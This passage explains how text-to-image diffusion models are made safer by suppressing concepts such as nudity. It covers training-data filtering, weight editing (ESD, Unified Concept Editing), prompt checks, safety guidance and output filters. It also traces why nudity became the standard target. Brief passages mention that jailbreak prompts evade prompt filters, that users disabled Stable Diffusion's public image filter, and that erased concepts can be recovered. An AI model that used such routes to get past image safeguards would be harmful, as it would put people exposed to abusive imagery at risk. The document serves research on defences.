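# How safety is defined for text-to-image generators, and what suppressing a chosen concept misses

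## How does an image generator work, and where can a concept be suppressed?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly released Stable Diffusion brought these programs to a wide public in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with one company's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Developers train generators on very large collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. Those collections contain pornography, gore and hateful imagery, and a generator can produce all three, sometimes when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

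In much of the research on making generators safe, a researcher names something that should not appear in the pictures, most often nudity, and alters the system so that it appears less often. The named thing is the target concept, and methods of this kind are called concept suppression. One kind, concept erasure, changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Another, safety guidance, leaves the weights alone and steers the generator while it produces a picture. The field uses these terms more loosely. For example, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the methods, uses "concept erasure" for both. The survey also defines "concept" broadly, to include objects such as the Eiffel Tower, a painter's style, abstract ideas such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as violence.

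### From noise to picture

Most generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a picture, add a random amount of noise to it, and have a neural network estimate the noise. They adjust the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the noise they added, and repeat this over millions of pictures. The trained network can estimate the noise in any grid of numbers, including one that is pure noise.

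Generation starts from such a grid. The network predicts the noise in it, the program subtracts a small part of that prediction, and the cycle repeats with the slightly cleaner result. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that estimating all the noise at once is extremely hard, so the program removes it in many small steps. A different starting grid gives a different picture for the same prompt.

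Denoising full-size pictures is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed version of the image, the latent space, and Stable Diffusion works the same way. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns to shrink pictures and restore them. At a reduction factor of 8, one of several they tried, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. All the denoising happens on this smaller grid, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the result into pixels.

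The text encoder is a network that converts the words of the prompt into vectors of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts to match each picture with its caption. At every denoising step, the image network uses these vectors through cross-attention. For each location in the grid, it computes how relevant each word is and combines the word vectors, giving more weight to the more relevant words. The word "horse" can therefore strongly affect one region of the picture and barely affect the sky.

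On its own this link between words and picture is rather weak, and most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without a condition, by blanking out the condition at random in some of the training examples. (Their conditions were class labels, such as dog breeds; a text prompt takes the same place.) The network can therefore make two noise predictions at each step, and the program combines them:

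$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c) = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the noise prediction with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon(z_t, c)$ is the prediction with the real one. The bracket holds the difference between them, which is the prompt's contribution to the prediction. The guidance scale $s$ multiplies that contribution. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the prediction for a cell is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Typical scales run up to 20, according to Schramowski and colleagues. Ho and Salimans found that a high scale improves individual samples but makes the samples as a group more alike.

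Newer generators often replace the U-Net, the convolutional network that does the denoising in Stable Diffusion, with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Many are also flow models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that connects noise and picture by a straight line and predicts the velocity along it, which can reduce the number of steps needed.

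### One prompt and five places to act

Schramowski and colleagues gave an early Stable Diffusion model the prompt "japanese body" 100 times, along with the same phrase for 49 other countries. The prompt doesn't mention nudity, and a web image search for phrases of this form returns things like comparisons of average body size. Yet an automatic classifier labeled over 75 percent of the pictures for Japan as nudes, and the average over all 50 countries was 35 percent. A developer can act at five places to prevent this, two of which come before anyone types the prompt.

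The earliest place to suppress a concept is the training data. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 training pictures closest to the phrase and found explicit nudity in 90 percent of them, so the model could have learned the association there. The makers of Stable Diffusion tried removing such pictures before training version 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski's group had assembled. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

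That comparison leaves room for doubt because the two versions differed in more than the filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the same generator repeatedly on collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were attempts to elicit something unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs was 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent of the training pictures were unsafe, and 16.6 percent when none were. Using a text encoder that had its own safety training lowered the latter figure to 9.6 percent. The researchers suspect that much of the rest comes from the generator's ability to combine what it has learned into new scenes. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1 percent of every model's pictures were unsafe, whatever its training data. Filtering therefore reduces unsafe outputs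 but doesn't eliminate them, and a developer who discovers a problem after training has to train again.

Concept erasure avoids the retraining by editing the weights of a finished model. The method of Gandikota and colleagues needs only a short text naming the target and 1,000 small updates to the weights. They also stress the advantage that the edit is part of the weights, so a person who downloads the model has no setting that turns it off.

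The system can check a prompt when it arrives. A list of forbidden words would let "japanese body" through, because the problem is what the model associates with those words. Current commercial systems use more capable checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that compares each request with the company's policies before generation starts. A system can also rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) proposes cleaning the prompt and generating the image from the cleaned version. *When Safety Collides* (2026) points out that prompt filters of all kinds are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts deliberately worded to get past them.

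The fourth place to suppress a concept is the denoising process. Safety guidance uses the same arithmetic as classifier-free guidance, but with the sign reversed. At each step, Schramowski and colleagues have the network make a third prediction, conditioned on a description of unwanted content, and shift the result away from it. This requires no training and can suppress nudity that isn't mentioned in the prompt. But safety guidance is part of the program that runs the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

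The last step is to check the finished picture. The first Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that withheld images it marked as unsafe. Because the code was public, users could disable the classifier, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that apparently generated the kinds of images it withholds without restriction. Users can't disable the check when a company keeps the model on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, passes every output through a monitoring model before showing it to the user.

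OpenAI lists measures at three of the five places: the training data, the prompt and the finished picture. On prompts that the company designed to produce violations, one of its two new models gave a harmless picture 77.0 percent of the time. The safeguards blocked another 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent would have reached the user as unsafe images. The share blocked varied widely by type of content. It was 89.1 percent for sexual content, where 10.4 percent of the prompts led to a harmless picture, and 11.9 percent for hate, where 87.7 percent did. A developer who gives the weights away cannot count on any of the blocking, because only the data filtering and the weight editing carry over with the model. This partly explains why researchers who work with open models have put so much effort into erasure.

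### Target, anchor, preserved content and detector

Taking a concept out of a generator raises the question of what should appear in its place. The usual answer is an anchor, a second concept whose pictures the model should produce when a prompt asks for the target. *SELECT* (2025) gives a general formula for erasure of this kind:

$$\Delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\; \Big[ D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big) \Big]$$

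$W$ is the original weights and $\Delta$ is the change to them. The function $f$ gives the model's behaviour on a concept, and $D$ measures how far two behaviours differ. The first term is small when the edited model responds to the target $c_t$ as the original model responded to the anchor $a$. The second is small when the edited model responds to all other concepts, $C_r$, as before. The number $\lambda$ sets how much damage to those concepts counts against success with the target.

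Someone has to choose what each of these symbols stands for. The target may be one word or a long list; Schramowski and colleagues used twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". For the anchor, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "dressed person" when the target is nudity, "person" when it is a celebrity and "cat" when it is Grumpy Cat. For objects, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses the parent category or, where no clear parent exists, a plainly different member of the same category. Other methods name no anchor and push the model away from the target, starting from the prediction for an empty prompt. The word "anchor" can also mean something else, as in *OPSD-Erase* (2026), where "anchor prompts" are harmless prompts whose pictures should stay the same.

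Such harmless prompts make up the content to preserve. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) divides this content into concepts that resemble the target and concepts unrelated to it. The similar concepts are usually harder to preserve. A model that can no longer draw one actor may well have trouble drawing others, so *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* samples 50 other celebrities to preserve. No list can be complete, so a report of little damage applies only to the concepts on the list.

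The remaining part is the detector, an automatic classifier that scores the results. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* defines the erasure rate as one minus the average detector score over the pictures that the edited model makes for target prompts. With a yes-or-no detector, that is the share of pictures in which the detector does not find the target, so the detector's errors directly affect the rate. Two detectors are common in this literature. *NudeNet* marks body parts in an image, giving each a label such as "exposed belly", a confidence score and a box around it. Q16, from Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting's *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), labels whole images as appropriate or inappropriate. It uses a version of CLIP that the researchers steered with people's moral ratings of pictures, so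 it reflects those raters' norms.

If a method reaches an erasure rate of 100 percent for nudity with NudeNet as the detector, then NudeNet marked none of the body parts the researchers count as nudity in pictures from the prompts they tried. The same model might still produce a propaganda poster for a terrorist group, or a convincing photograph of a real and fully dressed politician taking a bribe, and neither would lower the score. NudeNet has no labels for extremism, political imagery or self-harm, all of which OpenAI tracks alongside sexual content. Evidence that the target no longer appears supports the claim that the system does not cause harm only as far as the target, the prompts and the detector together cover the harms people have reason to worry about.

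## How do suppression methods turn a chosen word into a changed image?

Suppression methods usually start from a written term, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh". The text encoder turns the term into vectors, and the method uses those vectors to change the calculation that produces the picture. Four methods published between 2022 and 2024 show the main ways of doing this. Safe Latent Diffusion acts during denoising, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing change the weights, and SAFREE changes the encoded prompt. In the formulas below, $u$ stands for the encoded target (the unwanted content), $a$ for the anchor and $c$ for the user's prompt.

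### Steering away from the target during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise prediction, conditioned on the target text, to the two of classifier-free guidance. From it Schramowski and colleagues compute a safety term $\gamma$, which they subtract from the prompt's contribution:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, u) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

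The bracket in $\gamma$ is the difference that the target text makes to the prediction. If $\mu$ were 1 everywhere, the program would subtract this difference from every cell of the grid, and even a picture of a teapot would change. So the program sets $\mu$ separately for each cell, by subtracting the target's prediction from the prompt's. If the result is below a threshold $\lambda$, the program takes this as a sign that the prompt is leading toward the target, and sets $\mu$ to the size of the result multiplied by a large number, with a cap at 1. Otherwise $\mu$ is 0 and the cell keeps its ordinary value.

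Suppose the prediction for a cell is 0.2 with no prompt, 0.3 with the prompt and 0.35 with the target text. The method's medium setting has a threshold of 0.01 and a multiplier of 1,000. The difference is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, which is below the threshold, and 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 is above the cap of 1, so $\mu$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the cell gets 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.175 instead of the 0.95 that the ordinary formula would give. If the target's prediction had been 0.1, the difference would have been +0.2, which is above the threshold, and the cell would have stayed at 0.95. At this setting $\mu$ is almost always 0 or 1, because any difference below the threshold reaches the cap if its size is more than 0.001.

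Two further parts, a warm-up period and momentum, control the timing. The safety term stays off during the warm-up because the early steps lay out the composition, and a strong push then could produce a quite different picture. For momentum, the program keeps a running average of past safety terms and adds a fraction of it to the current one, so repeated pushes in the same direction grow stronger. It starts collecting this average during the warm-up, which helps when the unwanted content already fills much of the picture by the time the term switches on.

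Schramowski and colleagues suggest four settings for a run of about 50 steps. The weakest has 15 steps of warm-up, a threshold of 0 and no momentum. It usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave a nude in an oil painting unchanged. At the medium setting, the researchers saw bikinis appear on nude figures, and at the stronger settings the bikinis became more like dresses. Safe Latent Diffusion has no anchor to specify a replacement, so the rest of the prompt and the model's training determine what appears once the target's contribution is gone.

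The method also requires the generator to have learned what the target looks like, because otherwise its prediction for the target text would not provide a useful direction. The researchers therefore advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data.

### Training the avoidance into the weights

ESD applies much the same arithmetic once, during a short extra round of training. Gandikota and colleagues derive it from a statement about probabilities. They want the edited model to produce a picture $x$ with probability

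$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(u \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing the picture and $P(u \mid x)$ is the probability that the label $u$ fits it. Pictures that fit the label well become rarer, and the number $\eta$ sets how much rarer. Bayes' rule turns $P(u \mid x)$ into $P(x \mid u)P(u)/P(x)$. The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest. $P(u)$ doesn't depend on the picture, so it drops out:

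$$\nabla \log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P(x \mid u) - \nabla \log P(x)\big]$$

In a diffusion model, the noise prediction is this same gradient up to a scaling factor and a change of sign. Putting noise predictions in place of the gradients gives the value that the edited model should learn to predict when the prompt is the target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, u) \leftarrow \epsilon(z_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, u) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

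Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for a cell without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". The concept's direction in that cell is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The training value is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 with $\eta = 1$ and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 with $\eta = 3$. Classifier-free guidance magnifies the effect when someone uses the model. At a scale of 7.5, the original model's final value for this cell is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After training with $\eta = 1$, if the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the final value becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, so typing the target word now pushes the image away from the concept.

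The training needs no pictures because the model being edited produces its own partly denoised image from the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original model makes its two predictions for that image, the program combines them with the formula, and a small update moves the edited model's prediction toward the result. ESD does not depend on which pictures the model learned the concept from, whereas machine unlearning, as Xie and colleagues explain, tries to remove the influence of particular training examples.

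Gandikota and colleagues found that an edit's effect depends on which layers are trained. They compared two similar pictures of a car generated from different prompts. The cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words enter, contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed to the car's features either way.

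Training only the cross-attention layers works well for erasing a painter's style, because a user normally has to name the painter to get the style, and an edit to these layers acts mainly when the name appears. When the researchers trained the other layers to erase Van Gogh, aspects of his style also disappeared from pictures in many other artists' styles. This wider effect is useful for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt has no word for it, as with "japanese body", so the researchers trained the other layers for that purpose.

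A larger $\eta$ strengthens the erasure but degrades other pictures. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

ESD erases the difference between two predictions, which can be narrower than what people mean by the word. After the researchers erased "church", an image classifier still recognized a church in 54.2 percent of the pictures, down from 73.8 percent. The edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings.

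### Calculating the new weights directly

ESD takes many small training steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, reach their new weights in a single calculation. They edit the two matrices with which each cross-attention layer turns a word's vector into a key and a value. The key determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the value determines what it contributes there. For either matrix, with $W_{\text{old}}$ as the original, they look for the new matrix $W$ that minimizes

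$$\sum_i \big\| W u_i - W_{\text{old}}\, a_i \big\|^2 + \sum_j \big\| W r_j - W_{\text{old}}\, r_j \big\|^2$$

As in the general formula for erasure, the first part moves each target $u_i$ to its anchor $a_i$, and the second protects the concepts to preserve, $r_j$. Because the whole expression is a sum of squares, setting its derivative to zero gives an equation that can be solved for $W$:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_{\text{old}}\, a_i u_i^{\top} + \sum_j W_{\text{old}}\, r_j r_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i u_i u_i^{\top} + \sum_j r_j r_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

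This example uses single numbers in place of matrices and vectors. The old weight is 3, the target is 1, the anchor is 0.5 and the preserved concept is 2. The target's output should fall from 3 to 1.5, which needs a weight of 1.5. The preserved concept's output should stay at 6, which needs a weight of 3. The formula gives a weight of (1.5 × 1 + 6 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 2.7, so the target's output falls only to 2.7 and the preserved concept's output drops to 5.4. Real word vectors have hundreds of entries, so concepts that point in different directions interfere much less than this, but similar ones still interfere with each other.

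Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* that this leftover makes erasure incomplete. They show that an existing method of this type, which maps "naked" to "clothed", still produces nudity when the prompt is complex. Their version requires the target's output to equal the anchor's exactly, and among the matrices that satisfy this, it picks the one closest to the original. The inverse in the formula also may not exist when the list of concepts is short. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version of the objective with an additional term that guarantees the inverse exists.

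The same equation serves several purposes with different replacements. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues use "art" as the replacement when erasing the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, and an empty prompt when suppressing nudity. They even out the numbers of men and women in pictures of doctors by keeping "doctor" and adding adjustable amounts of "male" and "female". The edit changes only cross-attention, so it depends on the words of the prompt, as ESD's version for artists does. This probably explains why it removed less nudity than ESD's other version in the researchers' own test (49 percent compared with 64 percent).

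### Changing the encoded prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the prompt's vectors before they reach the image network. This has an advantage over filtering words, because a jailbreak made of nonsense syllables can pass a list of forbidden words, but the text encoder still places it in the same space as every other prompt.

SAFREE starts with a short list of phrases that describe the target, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and all the combinations of these vectors form the "unsafe" subspace. One phrase gives a line, and two usually give a plane. SAFREE then looks for the words that bring the prompt close to this subspace. It leaves out one word at a time, averages the vectors of the remaining words, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out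 a word makes the distance unusually large, that word was bringing the prompt closer to the target.

For a two-dimensional example, let the unsafe subspace be the horizontal axis and let the prompt have three words. The distance from the subspace is then the height above the axis.

| Word | Vector | Average of the other two | Distance from the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| nude | (4, 1) | (0.5, 3) | 3 |
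| woman | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| reading | (0, 3) | (2.5, 2) | 2 |

SAFREE flags a word if its distance is more than 1 percent above the mean distance of the other words. The distance for "nude" is 3 and the mean for the others is 2, so SAFREE flags it. The other two words fall below their limits. SAFREE then removes the horizontal part of the vector for "nude", changing it from (4, 1) to (0, 1). "Woman" keeps its vector (1, 3), including the small part that points along the unsafe axis.

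For a flagged word with vector $p$, the full operation is

$$p_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{prompt}}\,(1 - P_{\text{unsafe}})\,p, \qquad P_{\text{unsafe}} = C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

where the columns of $C$ are the vectors of the unsafe phrases. $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the unsafe subspace, and subtracting that part leaves the rest. $P_{\text{prompt}}$ moves the result back into the space that the prompt's own vectors span, so that the image network receives something resembling an ordinary prompt. It changes nothing in the example, because the three words already span the whole plane. In a space with hundreds of dimensions it can restore a little of the unsafe part. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing each flagged word with a blank. This suppressed nudity about as well, but the pictures were somewhat worse, which the researchers attribute to the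 disruption of the prompt's structure.

The method uses the altered prompt for only some of the denoising steps. The number of steps depends on the angle between the original and projected vectors. With the researchers' constants, it is 5 if the vectors point the same way and 7 if they are at right angles. A last component weakens some of the coarse structure that the altered prompt would otherwise add to the picture.

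Yoon and colleagues also timed the methods, using 100 denoising steps on one graphics processor. ESD took about 4,500 seconds to edit the model, and Unified Concept Editing took about one second. Both edited models then took 6.78 seconds per picture. SAFREE and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion needed no preparation but took over 9.8 seconds per picture.

### How the anchor changes the result

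Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD and SAFREE do not specify a replacement for the target concept, while Unified Concept Editing and many later methods require one, called an anchor. Chen and colleagues show that, in methods that calculate the weights directly, the change to the weights grows with the difference between target and anchor. A larger change carries a greater risk to the quality of all pictures.

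In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of anchor affects other concepts. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and checked them with an image classifier. When they erased "English springer" (a breed of spaniel) with an empty prompt as the anchor, the model stopped producing recognizable English springers and became worse at similar dogs. Most unrelated concepts hardly changed, but oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn these two recognizably only about 60 percent of the time.

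They then erased one concept from each group using seven anchors. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was also the least effective at erasing the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Of the remaining anchors, close relatives that were not synonyms, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved the other concepts best.

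Xie and colleagues point out that concept erasure assumes the model represents different concepts at least partly separately. Results from Bui and colleagues suggest that this holds fairly well for dogs and trucks, but much less well for different kinds of spaniel.

Finding a good related concept by hand is slow when there are many targets, so Bui and colleagues also built a method that searches during training for the mixture of concepts that currently makes the training loss largest. A synonym of the target scores low because the model's predictions for the two are already similar. Concepts that the edit is disturbing score high, and these tend to be the target's neighbors.

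Choosing an anchor is harder for nudity than for spaniels. "Naked" is a synonym, so it would erase little. An empty prompt doesn't specify what should appear, so the picture may lose the person. "Dressed person" keeps the person and adds clothes, but then a request for a classical marble nude should also produce a clothed figure. Choosing an anchor therefore means deciding what would be an acceptable answer to the request. *OPSD-Erase* warns that a poor choice can teach the model an unnatural or biased replacement.

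### What changes with newer generators

ESD's version for artists and Unified Concept Editing both work on cross-attention layers, which many newer generators lack. FLUX, an openly released transformer, processes the vectors for words and for parts of the picture together in shared attention layers. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that this leaves no separate text layer to which developers could transfer the older edits. Stable Diffusion 3 poses another problem because it combines the outputs of different text encoders before the layers that an edit would change. *GEM* (2026) reports that this prevented the use of Unified Concept Editing on that model.

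The influence of individual words can still be traced. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped parts of FLUX's attention calculation between the prompts "cat" and "dog". Swapping the keys changed the picture little, but swapping the values turned one animal into the other, which suggests that the values are a good place to intervene. Other methods avoid the shared layers. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applies direct calculations of the kind described above to FLUX's embedding layers, which prepare the input for the attention layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the CLIP text encoder and plugs it into FLUX without further training.

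Flow models also predict a velocity where older models predict noise. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* calls ESD incompatible with flow models for this reason. That seems too strong, because ESD's formula only combines predictions, and these can be velocities instead of noise. *GEM* includes a version of ESD adapted for FLUX. *Differential Vector Erasure* reports, however, that safety guidance methods like Safe Latent Diffusion perform much worse on flow models. Its own method also acts during generation, but it uses an anchor. It takes the difference between the velocities for the target and the anchor as a direction, and removes the part of the current velocity that lies along that direction.

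*OPSD-Erase*, from 2026, works on both kinds of generator. It addresses a problem that arises because generation takes many steps. Each step starts from the grid that the previous step produced, so an edited model soon reaches grids that the original model would not have produced. If the training never covered those grids, small errors can add up and the target can reappear. *OPSD-Erase* therefore trains the model on the grids that it reaches itself. To replace cats with dogs, the procedure is as follows:

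1. The model being edited starts from pure noise and runs through ten steps with a prompt such as "a small cat on a chair". The program stores the grid at every step.
2. At each stored grid, the edited model computes its next step for the cat prompt. A frozen copy of the original computes its next step from the same grid for "a small dog on a chair".
3. Training reduces the squared distance between the two steps.

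If $F(x_j, \cdot)$ is the grid that a model produces in one step from the stored grid $x_j$, the loss for a target prompt $u$ and its anchor prompt $a$ is

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| F_{\text{new}}(x_j, u) - F_{\text{old}}(x_j, a) \big\|^2$$

Half of the training prompts are harmless, such as "a teapot on a table". For these, the frozen copy gets the same prompt as the edited model, so training keeps the edited model's images close to the originals. The loss compares the results of denoising steps, so it works whether a model predicts noise or velocity. For sexual content, the researchers pair requests for unclothed people with matching descriptions of clothed people. They pair requests for violence or self-harm with peaceful, supportive or recovery-oriented scenes.

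The training sentences follow simple templates, so the researchers tested whether the cat-to-dog edit also works on prompts with different vocabulary and sentence structure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a vision-language model found a cat in 99 percent of the pictures before the edit and in 1 percent afterward. An older method did equally well on that test. For Z-Image, a newer flow model, half of the reworded prompts were in Chinese, although all the training prompts were in English. Cats appeared in 0.5 percent of the pictures after the edit, compared with 16 percent for the best of the other methods.

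Training with *OPSD-Erase* takes longer because the model has to generate pictures throughout. The method also doesn't guarantee that nobody can elicit the target, and the researchers tested only text prompts. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) and *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) both found that erased concepts can often return, although Gandikota and colleagues described ESD's removal as permanent in 2023.

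### No term for harm

All of these formulas work the same way whether the target is "nudity" or "garbage truck". Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase garbage trucks, golf balls and French horns because an image classifier can easily check for them. Yoon and colleagues present the free choice of target as a strength, noting that a person with post-traumatic stress disorder might find skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes distressing and want to filter them out.

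Each method takes a description of a concept as its target, then compares or shifts vectors. None of the formulas has a term for the harm a picture could do, the context in which someone will use it, or the consent of the person it shows. The target text of Safe Latent Diffusion contains the word "harm", but the text encoder turns it into a vector like any other word. Its effect depends on what the model learned from captioned pictures, and Schramowski and colleagues caution that what the model learned may reflect the attitudes of the social groups represented in the training data. They also note that reversing the direction of the guidance would make the model produce mainly inappropriate images.

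When an edit is trained to replace nude people with clothed ones, the loss treats a request for an anatomy illustration and a request for a fake nude of a named colleague alike, because both contain the target. The erasure term does not cover a fabricated photograph of the same colleague fully clothed at a political rally, and a nudity detector would not flag it either. If a similar request were among the prompts to preserve, the training would even penalize the edited model for departing from the original model's version of the fake.

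*FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure as optimizing a reward, so training favors pictures with a high score. A developer could in principle make that score depend on more than the presence of one concept. But a program would still have to compute the score from the prompt and the picture, and neither shows whether the person in the picture agreed to it.

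## Which targets were chosen, and why did nudity become the usual one?

The formulas work with any target, so the meaning of "safe" depends on which target people choose. Between 2022 and 2023, the target for Stable Diffusion changed from an unpublished list of sexual concepts to a broad set of harms, and then to the single word "nudity".

### The first image filter

Stable Diffusion's developers added an image filter three days before the model's public release in August 2022. The filter checks each finished picture with CLIP, which gives a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. The developers chose 17 concepts, described each in words and stored the vectors of those descriptions. If a picture's vector is too similar to any of the 17, the filter blacks out the picture.

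*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that all 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. Three further concepts represented depictions of children. These never blocked a picture by themselves, but they lowered the thresholds for the other 17, so the filter was stricter about sexual content when a child seemed to be present. The filter did not cover violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It also set no limits on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited with DALL-E at the time.

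The developers published the 17 vectors without the words behind them, saying they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this reason but think the secrecy did more harm than good. A company building an app on the model could not look up what the filter covered, so it might not have realized it needed its own check for violence.

### Twenty terms and seven categories

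Schramowski and colleagues chose a much broader target for Safe Latent Diffusion, also in 2022. They based it on the content policies of existing services such as DALL-E and wrote it as a string of 20 terms. Only two, "sexual" and "nudity", name sexual content directly. Five concern violence ("violence", "brutality", "cruelty", "weapons" and "blood"), and four concern mistreatment of other people ("hate", "harassment", "humiliation" and "child abuse"). Three concern suffering ("suffering", "harm" and "suicide"), and four concern crime ("illegal activity", "drug use", "theft" and "vandalism"). The last two are "bodily fluids" and "obscene gestures".

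Some targets are easier to see in a picture than others. Blood is visible, but a picture of a man carrying a television out of a house shows a theft only if the television isn't his. Unlike a text encoder, a person applying a content policy can ask who owns the television.

Schramowski and colleagues also needed a definition for their test set, I2P. They took it from a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote for people who document datasets. One question is whether the data include anything that might offend, insult or threaten anyone who views it directly, or otherwise cause anxiety. The detector Q16 is named after this question. For I2P, Schramowski's team narrowed the definition to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

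To find prompts, they described the categories with 26 keywords and phrases and searched Lexica, a public collection of pictures people made with Stable Diffusion. They took up to 250 prompts for each keyword and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. Few of the prompts contain offensive language, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5 percent of them as toxic.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that inappropriate content is not limited to the seven categories, varies between cultures and keeps changing, and that they had considered only pictures of "tangible acts". Their definition also depends on how a viewer reacts, so it fits a picture of a mutilated body well but may not fit a pleasant, believable picture that damages the reputation of the person in it.

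Sexual content was one of seven categories, and it did not have the highest share of unsafe pictures. With the original Stable Diffusion, the detectors marked 35 percent of the pictures from sexual prompts as inappropriate, compared with 43 percent for violence and 52 percent for shocking images. These figures are rough because Q16 also marks some unobjectionable pictures, but they are not evidence that nudity was the model's most frequent problem.

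### From twenty terms to one word

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues kept the I2P prompts but narrowed ESD's safety target to the prompt "nudity". For their main test, they generated a picture from each prompt and ran NudeNet on it, counting nine of its labels, all for exposed body parts. The number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. The prompts still came from all seven categories, but the test counted a picture made from a violent prompt only if it showed an exposed body part.

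The researchers reported a broader test in an appendix. They used both Q16 and NudeNet and included a version of ESD trained on the 20 terms from Safe Latent Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of pictures that at least one detector marked as inappropriate. Both versions of ESD were trained at the same strength ($\eta = 1$).

| I2P category | Original model | "Nudity" erased | 20 terms erased |
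|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 25 | 17 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 16 |
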